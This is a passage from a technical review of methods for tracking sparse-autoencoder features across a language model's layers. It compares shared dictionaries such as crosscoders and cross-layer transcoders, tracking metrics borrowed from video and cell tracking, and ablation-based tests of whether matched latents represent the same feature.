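Trackers have to match latents because each layer has its own dictionary. Researchers can avoid matching by training one dictionary on all the layers. Latent 500 then keeps its number at every layer, so nobody has to work out which latent corresponds to it at layer 13. Three designs do this, and they differ in what stays the same about a latent from layer to layer.

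| Design | Input | Reconstructs | Constant across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | The residual stream at one layer at a time | The same vector | The latent's direction |
| Crosscoder | The residual stream at all layers at once | All of those vectors | The latent's activation on each token |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at the latent's own layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | The latent's activation on each token |

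### Multi-layer sparse autoencoders

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained an ordinary TopK SAE but treated each layer's residual vector as a separate training example. For token $t$ and layer $\ell$,

$$\mathbf{h}_{t,\ell} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}_{t,\ell} - \mathbf{b}))), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{t,\ell} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{h}_{t,\ell} + \mathbf{b}$$

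The weights are the same at every layer but the activations can differ, so a researcher can see at which layers a latent is active on a given token. Lawson and colleagues found that many latents were active at only one layer on a given token, and that layer could change from token to token. They had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

To measure this, they treated the layer $L$ as a random variable whose probability is proportional to the latent's activation at each layer. With $J$ for the latent and $T$ for the token, they computed two ratios:

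$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J,T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

The first ratio is high if latents are active at many layers over a large sample of text. It was 54–88% in eight models. The second is high only if latents are active at many layers on the same token, and it was roughly 1–10%.

Short tracks are still possible when the second ratio is low. In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly across layers, $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ is 11.9. If the two ratios are 70% and 5%, the average variance on one token is 0.42. A latent equally active at two neighboring layers has a variance of 0.25, and one equally active at three has a variance of 0.67. The average latent would therefore last two or three layers by this measure, although the average probably mixes many single-layer latents with a few longer ones.

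Drift could explain some of the short lifetimes, because a multi-layer SAE has only one direction per latent. To correct for drift, Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens, a set of pretrained linear maps that translate each layer's vectors into the form used at the last layer. The first ratio fell to about 40% and the second rose, but most activity on a single token still stayed within a few layers. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output rather than to align features, so it may remove only part of the drift. A latent can also become inactive while its feature is still present, because only the 32 strongest latents are active at each layer.

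The design worked better for the Pythia models than for Gemma 2 2B. Replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.40–0.57 in the Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets a latent's direction change with depth and keeps its activation constant instead. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it by

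$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_\ell \mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}_\ell + \mathbf{b}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_\ell = \mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_\ell$$

and train it to minimize

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \mathbf{x}_\ell - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert \mathbf{d}^{\ell}_i \rVert$$

where $\mathbf{d}^{\ell}_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. These vectors can have any length, and the length shows how much the latent contributes at that layer.

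Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder on an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, which indicates that the SAEs had learned much of the same structure repeatedly. Most crosscoder latents peaked at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually, and many remained substantial at most or all layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted considerably, even where the latents remained strong.

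Crosscoders can also compare versions of a model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies them to snapshots from pre-training, instead of matching checkpoints as Stecher and colleagues did. Its results cover changes over training rather than across layers.

#### How many layers a crosscoder latent spans

Lindsey and colleagues give no percentage of latents that span several layers, and the literature search found none elsewhere. The nearest evidence comes from Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four models, and described each latent by a coherence score:

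$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell s^{\ell}_i}{\max_\ell s^{\ell}_i}$$

The score is 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if all eight matter equally. When $s$ is the length of the decoder vector, the average score in Pythia-410M is above 7. When $s$ is the relative change in the latent's activation after setting one layer's input to zero, the average is about 2.

Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features, but neither score measures how many layers a feature lasts. The second score can understate this because it measures which layers the encoder relies on. If a feature is present at all eight layers but easiest to read at one, the encoder may use only that one. The first score can overstate it. A latent that detects digits can have long decoder vectors at every layer simply because digits affect the activations at every layer.

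Their own design builds the weights for all layers from a small set of common factors and hides each layer's input with a 5% probability during training. Together, these changes doubled the second score in Pythia-410M, while the common factors alone left it at about 2. In Gemma 2 2B, the number of latents that GPT-4o mini classified as representing a meaningful concept rose from 405 to 3,319.

The latents' greater usefulness doesn't seem to come from relying on more layers. The table gives average F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) on six tasks with Gemma 2 2B, from one training run per design.

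| Dictionary | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | 51.2 |
| Separate SAEs | 64.8 |
| Common factors and hidden layers | 73.0 |
| Common factors only | 81.9 |

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains a separate transcoder to predict the output of each MLP. In the cross-layer version, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

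$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}_\ell), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{m}}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} \mathbf{W}^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{a}^{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the latents at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{\mathbf{m}}_\ell$ is the estimated MLP output. Each latent starts at one specific layer. If the MLPs at layers 5 to 9 all strengthen one feature, a single latent at layer 5 can represent all five contributions.

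Ameisen and colleagues use these latents to build an attribution graph, which shows how the latents contributed to the model's output on one prompt.

1. Replace every MLP with its reconstruction, and add an error term so that the result matches the original model exactly on this prompt.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalization at their original values. The effect of one latent on the input to another is then linear.
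3. Make a node for each input token, active latent, error term and likely output token.
4. Compute the strength of the link from each source $s$ to each target $t$.
5. Remove the nodes and links with little influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about 20% of the explained behavior.

For two latents, the strength in step 4 is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (\mathbf{d}^{\ell}_s)^\top J_{\ell \to t}\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

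where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\mathbf{d}^{\ell}_s$ its decoder vector at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{e}_t$ the target's encoder direction, and $J_{\ell\to t}$ the Jacobian of the frozen network between them. The links into a latent add up to its total input. Frozen attention leaves out why the model moved information from one token to another, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

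Per-layer transcoders mix the causal links of an attribution graph with the identity links of a track, because a persistent feature appears as a chain of latents that activate one another. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's counterpart for the model to supply, they gave a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to latents at layer 1. For one capital-city analogy, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Their replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that passes only through latents and not error terms. On a different example prompt, it was 0.37 with per-layer transcoders and 0.61 with the cross-layer one, which also scored higher on average over a larger set of prompts.

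Shorter paths can hide steps that the model takes. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce one another. The cross-layer graph leaves this out. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graph is unfaithful if the model works this way. They also changed activations in both the frozen replacement and the real model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the mismatch grew over later layers.

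### How the sparsity penalty affects a feature's apparent lifetime

The crosscoder's penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, so a latent with a vector of length 1 at each of 16 layers gets 16 times the penalty of a latent with a single such vector. Ameisen and colleagues instead concatenate the decoder vectors and penalize the length of the result, which is only $\sqrt{16} = 4$ times as large for the 16-layer latent. Their penalty favors latents that extend over many layers, whereas the crosscoder's favors latents confined to a few. Which layers a latent seems to span therefore depends partly on how researchers trained the dictionary.

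*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the first rule can make a shared feature look exclusive to one place. Its crosscoder spans two models, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, instead of several layers, but the penalty has the same form.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak decoder vector to zero. Suppose a feature with activation 1 contributes vectors of length 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 at three layers. With $\lambda = 0.4$, training the crosscoder sets each length $d$ to minimize $(s-d)^2 + 0.4d$, where $s$ is the true length. The minimum is at $d = s - 0.2$, or at zero if that is negative. The lengths become 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so the feature seems absent from the third layer.

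In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one feature with separate latents for different layers. Two latents that are active on the same tokens, one writing only to layer 12 and the other only to layer 13, add exactly as much to the loss as one latent that writes to both. Training therefore doesn't favor the single latent, so a shared dictionary can break up a track just as a matching algorithm can.

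To find false exclusives, Minder and colleagues took each latent $j$ that seemed to belong only to the chat model and found the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations $\mathbf{x}_t$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta f_j(t)\,\mathbf{d}_j - \mathbf{x}_t \rVert^2$$

They divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Repeating the test on the reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction detects decoupling. Most of the 3,176 apparently exclusive latents failed. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both problems because it has no direct penalty on decoder length and limits how many latents can be active, which discourages using two for one feature. Applying the test between layers would mean fitting a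 new direction as well as a multiple, because a feature whose direction had rotated by 90 degrees would otherwise seem to be absent.

Latents that are exclusive to one model or layer may also be harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one of two models were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated contexts. They suggest this happens because latents compete. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to cover more cases to be worth including. The competition could be stronger across 18 layers, where a latent for a feature that lasts one layer competes with latents that are useful at all 18.

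In cross-layer transcoders, the bias is toward early layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, with 360 active latents per token. When these were selected from all layers together, layer 3 had 13.8 active latents on average, layer 16 had 14.4 and layer 36 had 0.9. The middle layers have a large share because they are the hardest to reconstruct, but layer 3 is easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its share to early latents being able to write to every later layer with little extra penalty. A JumpReLU version on the same model had between 1.35 and 28.49 active latents per layer. The number of features counted as starting at each layer would therefore differ between the two versions.

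### One number for several features

Fixing identity in advance can also merge distinct features. Suppose an early layer represents the word "bomb" and a later one represents danger, and both features are active on the same tokens in the training text. A crosscoder can represent both with one latent, whose direction then seems to drift. So drift in a crosscoder is no better proof that a single feature is turning than drift in Henry's separately computed directions.

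The reverse problem arises when a feature starts at layer 9 on some tokens and at layer 14 on others. A crosscoder uses the same decoder vectors for every token, so one latent cannot represent both cases exactly. Results from multi-layer SAEs suggest this may be common, although drift makes those results hard to interpret. Lawson and colleagues first tried a joint design like the crosscoder but abandoned it, partly because a single activation for all layers cannot show at which layer a feature appears.

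A defender of crosscoders could reply that matching makes similar mistakes, and that researchers can test a shared latent the way they test a track, by removing its contribution at layer 9 and checking whether its contribution at layer 14 disappears too. Researchers would then treat the latent's number as a hypothesis that the two vectors belong to one feature.

Sharing a dictionary doesn't prevent splitting either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent in their cross-layer transcoder was active on all of them. Latents also became more specific as the dictionary grew. A developer who wants to monitor one concept would still have to group latents by hand or with a transport plan.

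### Training costs

Training a multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for every layer, given the same number of tokens. A crosscoder needs about twice as much compute as separate SAEs to reach the same loss, according to Lindsey and colleagues. Limiting each latent to a window of neighboring layers reduced training compute but raised the loss proportionally, and no window width gave an especially good tradeoff.

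Cross-layer transcoders need a decoder matrix for every pair of starting and target layers. For the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, that is 351 matrices instead of 26. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents on that model takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million latents on the 9B version takes 3,844 hours. They argue that this much compute is reasonable because a cross-layer transcoder needs far fewer latents, and they found that it did at least as well as per-layer transcoders trained with the same compute. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times as fast by decoding only the active latents.

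Researchers generally have to retrain a shared dictionary to add a layer to it. With separate SAEs, they only have to train one for the new layer, and for Gemma 2 they can download SAEs for every layer.

### The same choice in video tracking

Many video trackers detect the objects in each frame, then match them across frames. Others use one network for both jobs. TrackFormer and MOTR, two transformer trackers from 2021, give each object a vector called a track query and use it to find the object in the next frame, so the new position is already linked to the object's identity.

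The two jobs can interfere with each other. MOTRv2 (2022) added a separately trained detector because these joint trackers fell behind mainly because of poor detection. Crosscoders can have a similar weakness. In Demou and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder's reconstruction error was about twice that of separate SAEs.

Joint video trackers learn identity from footage in which people have marked the same object in every frame. Shared dictionaries have no such labels, because nobody can mark the same feature at every layer. A crosscoder therefore has to infer identity from whichever features reconstruct the activations most sparsely.

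### Using both approaches

A cross-layer transcoder is better for explaining a single output because it avoids repeated copies of a persistent feature, which would clutter the graph. A crosscoder suits a researcher who wants a compact list of features over a fixed range of layers. Separate SAEs with a tracker make more sense when the researcher wants to find where a concept starts or changes, needs a probability for each link, or already has good SAEs. A multi-layer SAE is a compromise, since it shows activity layer by layer but loses features whose direction changes between layers.

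A crosscoder could also check a tracker's output. The procedure proposed below uses decoder vectors so that every comparison stays within one layer and needs no correction for drift.

1. Train a BatchTopK crosscoder on the layers that the tracks cross, using different text from the SAEs.
2. At each layer, compare the track's latent with the crosscoder's decoder vectors for that layer, and confirm the best match by comparing activation patterns.
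3. Write down the number of the matching crosscoder latent at each layer.
4. Repeat with crosscoders trained from other seeds, and with tracks assembled from random latents, to see how much agreement to expect by chance.

| Crosscoder numbers along the track | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The same throughout | The crosscoder supports the track |
| One number up to layer 12, another from layer 13 on | An identity switch in the track, or latent decoupling in the crosscoder |
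| A different number at one layer only | Probably a poor match at that layer |
| Two tracks with the same number at different layers | The tracker may have broken one feature into two tracks |
| Two tracks with the same number at the same layers | The SAEs may have split the feature, or the crosscoder may have joined two features |

Requiring agreement at every layer would be too strict. If each match is independently correct 80% of the time, a correct track across six layers would agree throughout only 26% of the time. A lasting change of number is stronger evidence of a switch than a single mismatch, especially if it occurs at the same layer with several seeds.

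Agreement is also weaker evidence when two features are nearly always active on the same tokens, because a tracker that relies on activation patterns and a crosscoder are both likely to treat them as one. Texts in which only one of the two occurs would help separate them. For harmfulness and refusal, these could be harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

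## Testing whether a track is right

Researchers test video trackers on footage in which people have marked every object by hand. Metrics score the tracker's output against the marked tracks. Nobody has marked features across a model's layers, so researchers can't yet use these metrics on real models. The metrics still help in designing a test because they penalize different errors.

### What the metrics reward

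The metrics pair a tracker's detections with the true ones. A true positive (TP) is a correct pair, a false negative (FN) is a true detection that the tracker missed, and a false positive (FP) is a detection with no true counterpart. MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), long the standard metric, adds up the errors:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{FN} + \text{FP} + \text{IDSW}}{\text{true detections}}$$

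where IDSW is the number of times that a true object's track number changes. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, examined the ten best trackers on a video benchmark and found that detection errors affected MOTA about 99 times as much as identity switches did. MOTA also ignores one kind of identity error. If a feature ends at layer 12 and an unrelated one starts at layer 13, a tracker can join them into one track and still score a perfect 1.

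IDF1 pairs whole tracks instead. Each true track gets at most one predicted track, and only the detections on which the two agree count as correct (IDTP). The remaining true detections are IDFN and the remaining predicted ones IDFP:

$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{\text{IDTP}}{\text{IDTP} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{IDFN} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{IDFP}}$$

IDF1 measures identity over the whole track, but it can penalize correct detections. If a feature lasts ten layers and the tracker splits it into pieces of six and four, IDF1 is 0.60. Deleting the shorter piece would raise the score to 0.75.

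Luiten and colleagues designed HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) to give detection and identity equal weight:

$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA} \cdot \text{AssA}}, \qquad \text{DetA} = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

AssA averages a score over all true positives. The score for each one is the number of detections shared by the true track and the predicted track that contain it, divided by the number that belong to either track. The full metric repeats this at 19 thresholds for how close a detection must be to count as a match, and averages the results.

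GOSPA (generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment) is a distance, so lower is better. For tracking, *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric* (Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson, 2016) recommends the simplest form, which adds the position errors of the correct detections to a penalty of $c/2$ for each missed or false detection. The cutoff $c$ is the largest error that still counts as a detection. A gate at a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to $c \approx 0.77$. If a tracker finds one feature with an error of 0.1, misses another and reports a false one, GOSPA is 0.87. Without the false detection, it would be 0.49.

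GOSPA scores each frame separately, so the numbers assigned to tracks don't affect the score. *A metric on the space of finite sets of trajectories* (Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson, 2016) adds a penalty $\gamma$ each time a true track's match switches from one estimated track to another, and half that penalty when a true track gains or loses a match.

### Two trackers with the same detections

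Suppose a model represents harmfulness and refusal as two separate features at every layer from 11 to 20. Two trackers each find all 20 latents and report no false ones. Both swap the two features at layer 16, but one corrects the swap at layer 17 and the other never does.

| Metric | Permanent swap | Brief swap |
|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| IDF1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| HOTA | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| GOSPA, summed over layers (lower is better) | 0 | 0 |
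| GOSPA with a switching penalty of $2c$ (lower is better) | $4c$ | $2c$ |

MOTA ranks the worse tracker higher for a developer who wants to carry the label "refusal" from layer 11 to layer 20. The permanent swap would leave that label on the harmfulness latent, but MOTA counts it as only two switches, one for each feature. It counts the brief swap as four because the correction adds two more.

In the permanent swap, each detection's true and predicted tracks share five detections, and each track has five that the other lacks. AssA is therefore $5/15 = 0.33$, and HOTA, which here is its square root, is 0.58. In the brief swap, 18 detections score $9/11$ and the two at layer 16 score $1/19$, so AssA, the average of these scores, is 0.74 and HOTA is 0.86.

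The last row depends on the penalty $\gamma$. The metric uses the explanation of the errors that gives the smallest total. For the brief swap, that explanation keeps the original partners and accepts two wrong positions at layer 16, for a total of $2c$. The permanent swap scores $2\gamma$. A researcher who set $\gamma$ below $c$ would therefore get the same ranking as with MOTA.

HOTA seems the best metric for scoring tracks across layers. It scores the whole track, and its main weakness in video, that later frames affect the score of earlier ones, doesn't matter for an offline tracker. It also allows fair comparisons between models of different depth. If a feature lasts through all the layers and its track number changes once, halfway, HOTA is 0.71 in both a 26-layer and a 46-layer model, whereas MOTA is 0.96 in the 26-layer model and 0.98 in the 46-layer one.

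### Scoring splits

None of these metrics measures whether a tracker has recorded which feature came from which. Cell biologists need this information, and *CHOTA* (Kaiser, Ulman and Rosenhahn, 2024) extends HOTA to include it. It counts two detections as part of the same trajectory if they have the same track number or if one track is an ancestor of the other. When a cell divides, each daughter shares a trajectory with the parent but not with the other daughter.

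Suppose a feature for animals lasts from layer 11 to layer 15, then splits into features for pets and wild animals that last from layer 16 to layer 20. A tracker finds all 15 latents and groups them correctly into three tracks, but reports the two later tracks as unrelated births. HOTA is still 1, but CHOTA is lower. In CHOTA, each animal detection scores $5/15$, because its true trajectory contains all 15 detections and the tracker connected only five. Each later detection scores $5/10$. The average over all 15 detections is 0.44, and CHOTA is its square root, 0.67.

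Kaiser and colleagues deleted every parent-daughter link from otherwise perfect cell tracks. CHOTA fell to about 50%, while TRA, the main metric of a long-running cell-tracking competition, stayed near 100%. TRA is based on the number of edits needed to correct the tracker's graph, and divisions are a tiny part of that graph, with only 168 in the test recordings compared with 73,178 cell detections. On the same recordings, a leading tracker scored 0.98 on TRA but only 0.03 on a metric that counts only complete, error-free tracks.

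The average score over links can therefore be high even when hardly any whole track is right. The same could easily happen with SAE latents, since most published results are scores for single links. CHOTA would also require labels identifying which splits the model itself made, and researchers can't yet reliably separate those from splits caused by the SAEs.

### Substitutes for labelled tracks

#### A language model that compares descriptions

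The usual substitute is to have a language model compare the descriptions of two matched latents. This takes little compute and needs no access to the network, but it mostly tests whether the latents share a topic. Balagansky and colleagues gave their judge an example of a top-scoring pair in which one latent is for words about data labeling and the other is for labels or identifiers in structured formats. A tracker could switch between two such features without lowering its score.

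Descriptions also hide absorption, as with the animal latent that does not activate on elephants. A judge's ratings also vary between runs, so Cao and colleagues ran theirs five times. A judge is therefore most useful for finding gross errors, such as a refusal track that leads to a punctuation latent, and only if researchers also have it rate random pairs.

#### Co-activation

Co-activation can detect relationships that descriptions miss, as Balagansky and colleagues found in the early layers, but it cannot distinguish two features that nearly always occur together.

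The test is also circular if the tracker used activation patterns to choose its links. Testing on new text only partly solves this, because harmfulness and refusal will be correlated in most new text too. A better test uses text in which only one of the two occurs.

#### Replacing a latent with its match

If two latents represent the same feature, replacing one with the other should not harm the model's predictions. But in experiments by Cao and colleagues, this test barely distinguished between methods whose judged accuracy differed several-fold.

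This may be because replacing one latent changes the activation too little to affect the loss much, even when the match is bad. For example, if a latent supplies 1% of an activation's squared length, replacing its direction with one at a cosine of 0.9 changes the activation by 0.2% of its squared length. Using a much worse match, at a cosine of 0.5, changes it by 1%, the same as deleting the latent. Dividing the error by the latent's own contribution, instead of by the whole activation, would make the difference between the two matches visible.

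Replacing many latents at once has a larger effect but is harder to interpret. Balagansky and colleagues used only their closest matches and left the other latents on the old layer's decoder. Explained variance rose as they made the cutoff for a match stricter. They take this as evidence that a low matching error reflects shared meaning. But the strictest cutoff uses no matches, so the trend could also mean that keeping the old decoder works better than matching.

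#### Ablation

The deactivation test of Laptev and colleagues ablates a latent, or removes its contribution, to show that a later latent depends on it. This does not show that the two latents are the same feature. A test of whether they are the same should compare the effects of ablating each one in turn.

#### Planted features

Researchers can build artificial activations from known features, so they have the right answer to check against. The standard model in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 planted features, some arranged in a four-level hierarchy. Chanin uses two scores on it. One is the average cosine similarity between each latent and the planted direction it is paired with. The other is an F1 score for whether a latent is active on the same samples as its planted feature.

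Both cosine and F1 are necessary. If an animal latent points in exactly the right direction but misses 20% of animals because of absorption, its cosine is 1 but its F1 is 0.89. Tests on real models don't give results this clear.

However, the findings hold only for the kind of data the researchers generated. For example, Korznikov and colleagues found near-perfect recovery only for TopK SAEs, and only when all the planted features were equally common. These benchmarks also have only one layer. To test a tracker, someone would have to decide how planted features turn, split and end from layer to layer, and a tracker built on the same assumptions would have an unfair advantage.

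### A model test: removing a latent and its match

Li's November 2026 study of image models comes closest to a proper test of identity. It compares SAEs trained from different seeds at a single layer of a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors. It does not compare layers, but its design is strict, and researchers could adapt most of it to do so.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, where a setting is a combination of encoder, layer and number of latents. The test then has four steps.

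1. Choose 128 latents from each SAE, and pair each with its partner in the other four SAEs by optimal assignment on decoder cosine. This gives 2,560 pairs per setting.
2. Subtract the first latent's contribution from every token at that layer, run the remaining layers, and record the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in the encoder's output.
3. Do the same with the partner, using the partner's own activations, and record the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$.
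4. Compute the output error over 500 images that neither SAE saw in training:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the first effect. For example, a partner just passes if removing it produces the same effect at half the strength.

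| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 | 70% |

Changing the threshold changes these shares but not their order. At DINOv2 layer 6, the share is 7.5% with a threshold of 0.1 and 16.3% with a threshold of 0.5.

#### Controls

In Li's controls, pairs rarely passed by accident. Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values and matched latents to them in the same way. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When Li shuffled the partners among the sampled latents, no pairs passed in 4,608 attempts. In two settings, Li also trained SAEs on random noise with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

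Li ran another check that is directly relevant to trackers that use decoder cosine. Li copied each SAE and shuffled the copy's encoder, so that every latent kept its decoder direction but became active on different tokens. All 640 pairs had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed.

A stricter similarity rule wasn't enough either. At DINOv2 layer 6, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, so Paulo and Belrose would count them as shared latents, but 208 failed. The pass rate for such pairs was 59% there, 79% for SigLIP and 89% for the smaller SAEs at DINOv2 layer 11.

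Splitting explains few of the failures. Li let a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE replace the first latent. In the setting with 1,790 passes, this raised the total only to 1,852.

#### The layer error

Running the remaining layers for every pair takes a lot of compute, so Li also computed the same error at the layer where the latents are. Let the two latents have activations $h$ and $h'$ and unit decoder directions with cosine $c$. The squared difference between their contributions, summed over tokens, is

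$$\sum h^2 + \sum h'^2 - 2c\sum hh'$$

Dividing by $\sum h^2$ gives the layer error:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $r$ is the overall strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's, and $\rho$ is the activation similarity defined earlier. Suppose the latents are equally strong ($r = 1$) and their directions nearly agree ($c = 0.95$). If $\rho = 0.80$, the error is $2 - 2 \times 0.76 = 0.48$, which is above the limit of 0.25, so the pair fails. Raising $\rho$ to 0.95 reduces the error to $2 - 2 \times 0.9025 \approx 0.20$, so the pair passes.

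The formula also shows that the usual gate is loose. For a given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair can pass only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two latents are active on exactly the same tokens.

In each setting, the layer error mispredicted the full test's outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs, while a rule that used only the encoder and decoder cosines mispredicted it for 57 to 86. At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer error added 0.01 seconds per pair and the full test added 1.08 seconds. Li added the layer error and the shuffled partners after seeing the main results, but the layer error kept its advantage on new images and on a second sample of latents.

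The layer error misses some real differences. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and this disagreement persisted on a third set of images. Two contributions can be similar at one layer but have different effects later, so important links still need the full test.

### Adapting the test to layers

To test a link between layers 12 and 13, a researcher would remove the latent at layer 12, separately remove its match at layer 13, and compare how each removal changes the model's output. The two changes would differ even for a feature that continues perfectly, because removing it at layer 12 also hides it from layer 13's attention block and MLP, while removing it after layer 13 does not.

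A positive control could measure this unavoidable error. The researcher would subtract the same vector in two separate runs, before layer 13 in one and after it in the other, and compare the effects. If the control has an error of 0.10, a match with an error of 0.15 is nearly as good as it could be. If the control has an error of 0.30, a limit of 0.25 would reject even a perfect match. This will probably happen more often as the distance between the layers grows, so each distance needs its own limit.

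The layer error also needs a correction. The cosine $c$ would have to compare the second direction with the direction forecast from the first, as in the earlier motion models, and $r$ would have to account for the growth of the residual stream. The activation similarity $\rho$ needs no change.

A pass would mean that removing either latent has the same effect on the output, so two different features with the same effect would also pass. That may be good enough for a developer who wants to suppress a behavior, but someone who wants to know what the model represents would need more evidence.

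### Calibrating a track's confidence

A tracker's confidence is calibrated if the links it gives a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. An adapted ablation test could check this.

1. Run the tracker and group its links by stated probability, for example 50–60% and 85–95%.
2. Draw about 200 links at random from each group.
3. Test them on text that neither the SAEs nor the tracker used.
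4. Measure how often wrong links pass, using controls, and how often right ones do, using planted features or positive controls.
5. Correct the observed pass rate for both kinds of error.

Let $q_0$ be the pass rate of wrong links and $q_1$ that of right ones. If a share $p$ of the links in a group are right, the expected pass rate is $s = pq_1 + (1-p)q_0$, so

$$p = \frac{s - q_0}{q_1 - q_0}$$

Suppose 63% of the links in the 90% group pass, with $q_0 = 0.01$ and $q_1 = 0.80$. Then $p = 0.62/0.79 \approx 0.78$, which is below the stated 0.90, so the tracker is overconfident. The researcher can fit a curve from stated to measured probability on half of the links and check the curve on the other half.

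Shuffled matches give the simplest estimate of $q_0$, but they make the test look too good. Most shuffled partners are unrelated to the latent, whereas a tracker's wrong links mostly go to latents similar to the right one. The second-best candidate for each latent is a harder control. Some will be partly right, for example when a feature has split, so they give a high estimate of $q_0$. If second-best candidates pass 10% of the time, $p$ in the example falls only to 0.76, which doesn't change the conclusion.

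Random dictionaries can also serve as a control for the whole tracker. If a researcher runs it on SAEs with frozen random directions, any long, confident tracks it produces come from the method rather than from learned features. The comparison is fair only if the random and trained SAEs have a similar number of active latents. In Li's study, the random SAEs had about 1,177 active latents per token at DINOv2 layer 6, while the trained ones had 552. This control would therefore need SAEs with a fixed number of active latents.

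Calibrating single links doesn't calibrate whole tracks, because errors may cluster in a few tracks. So the researcher should also compare the first and last latents of each track directly, wherever the positive control shows that the test still works over that distance.

### A benchmark against simple matching

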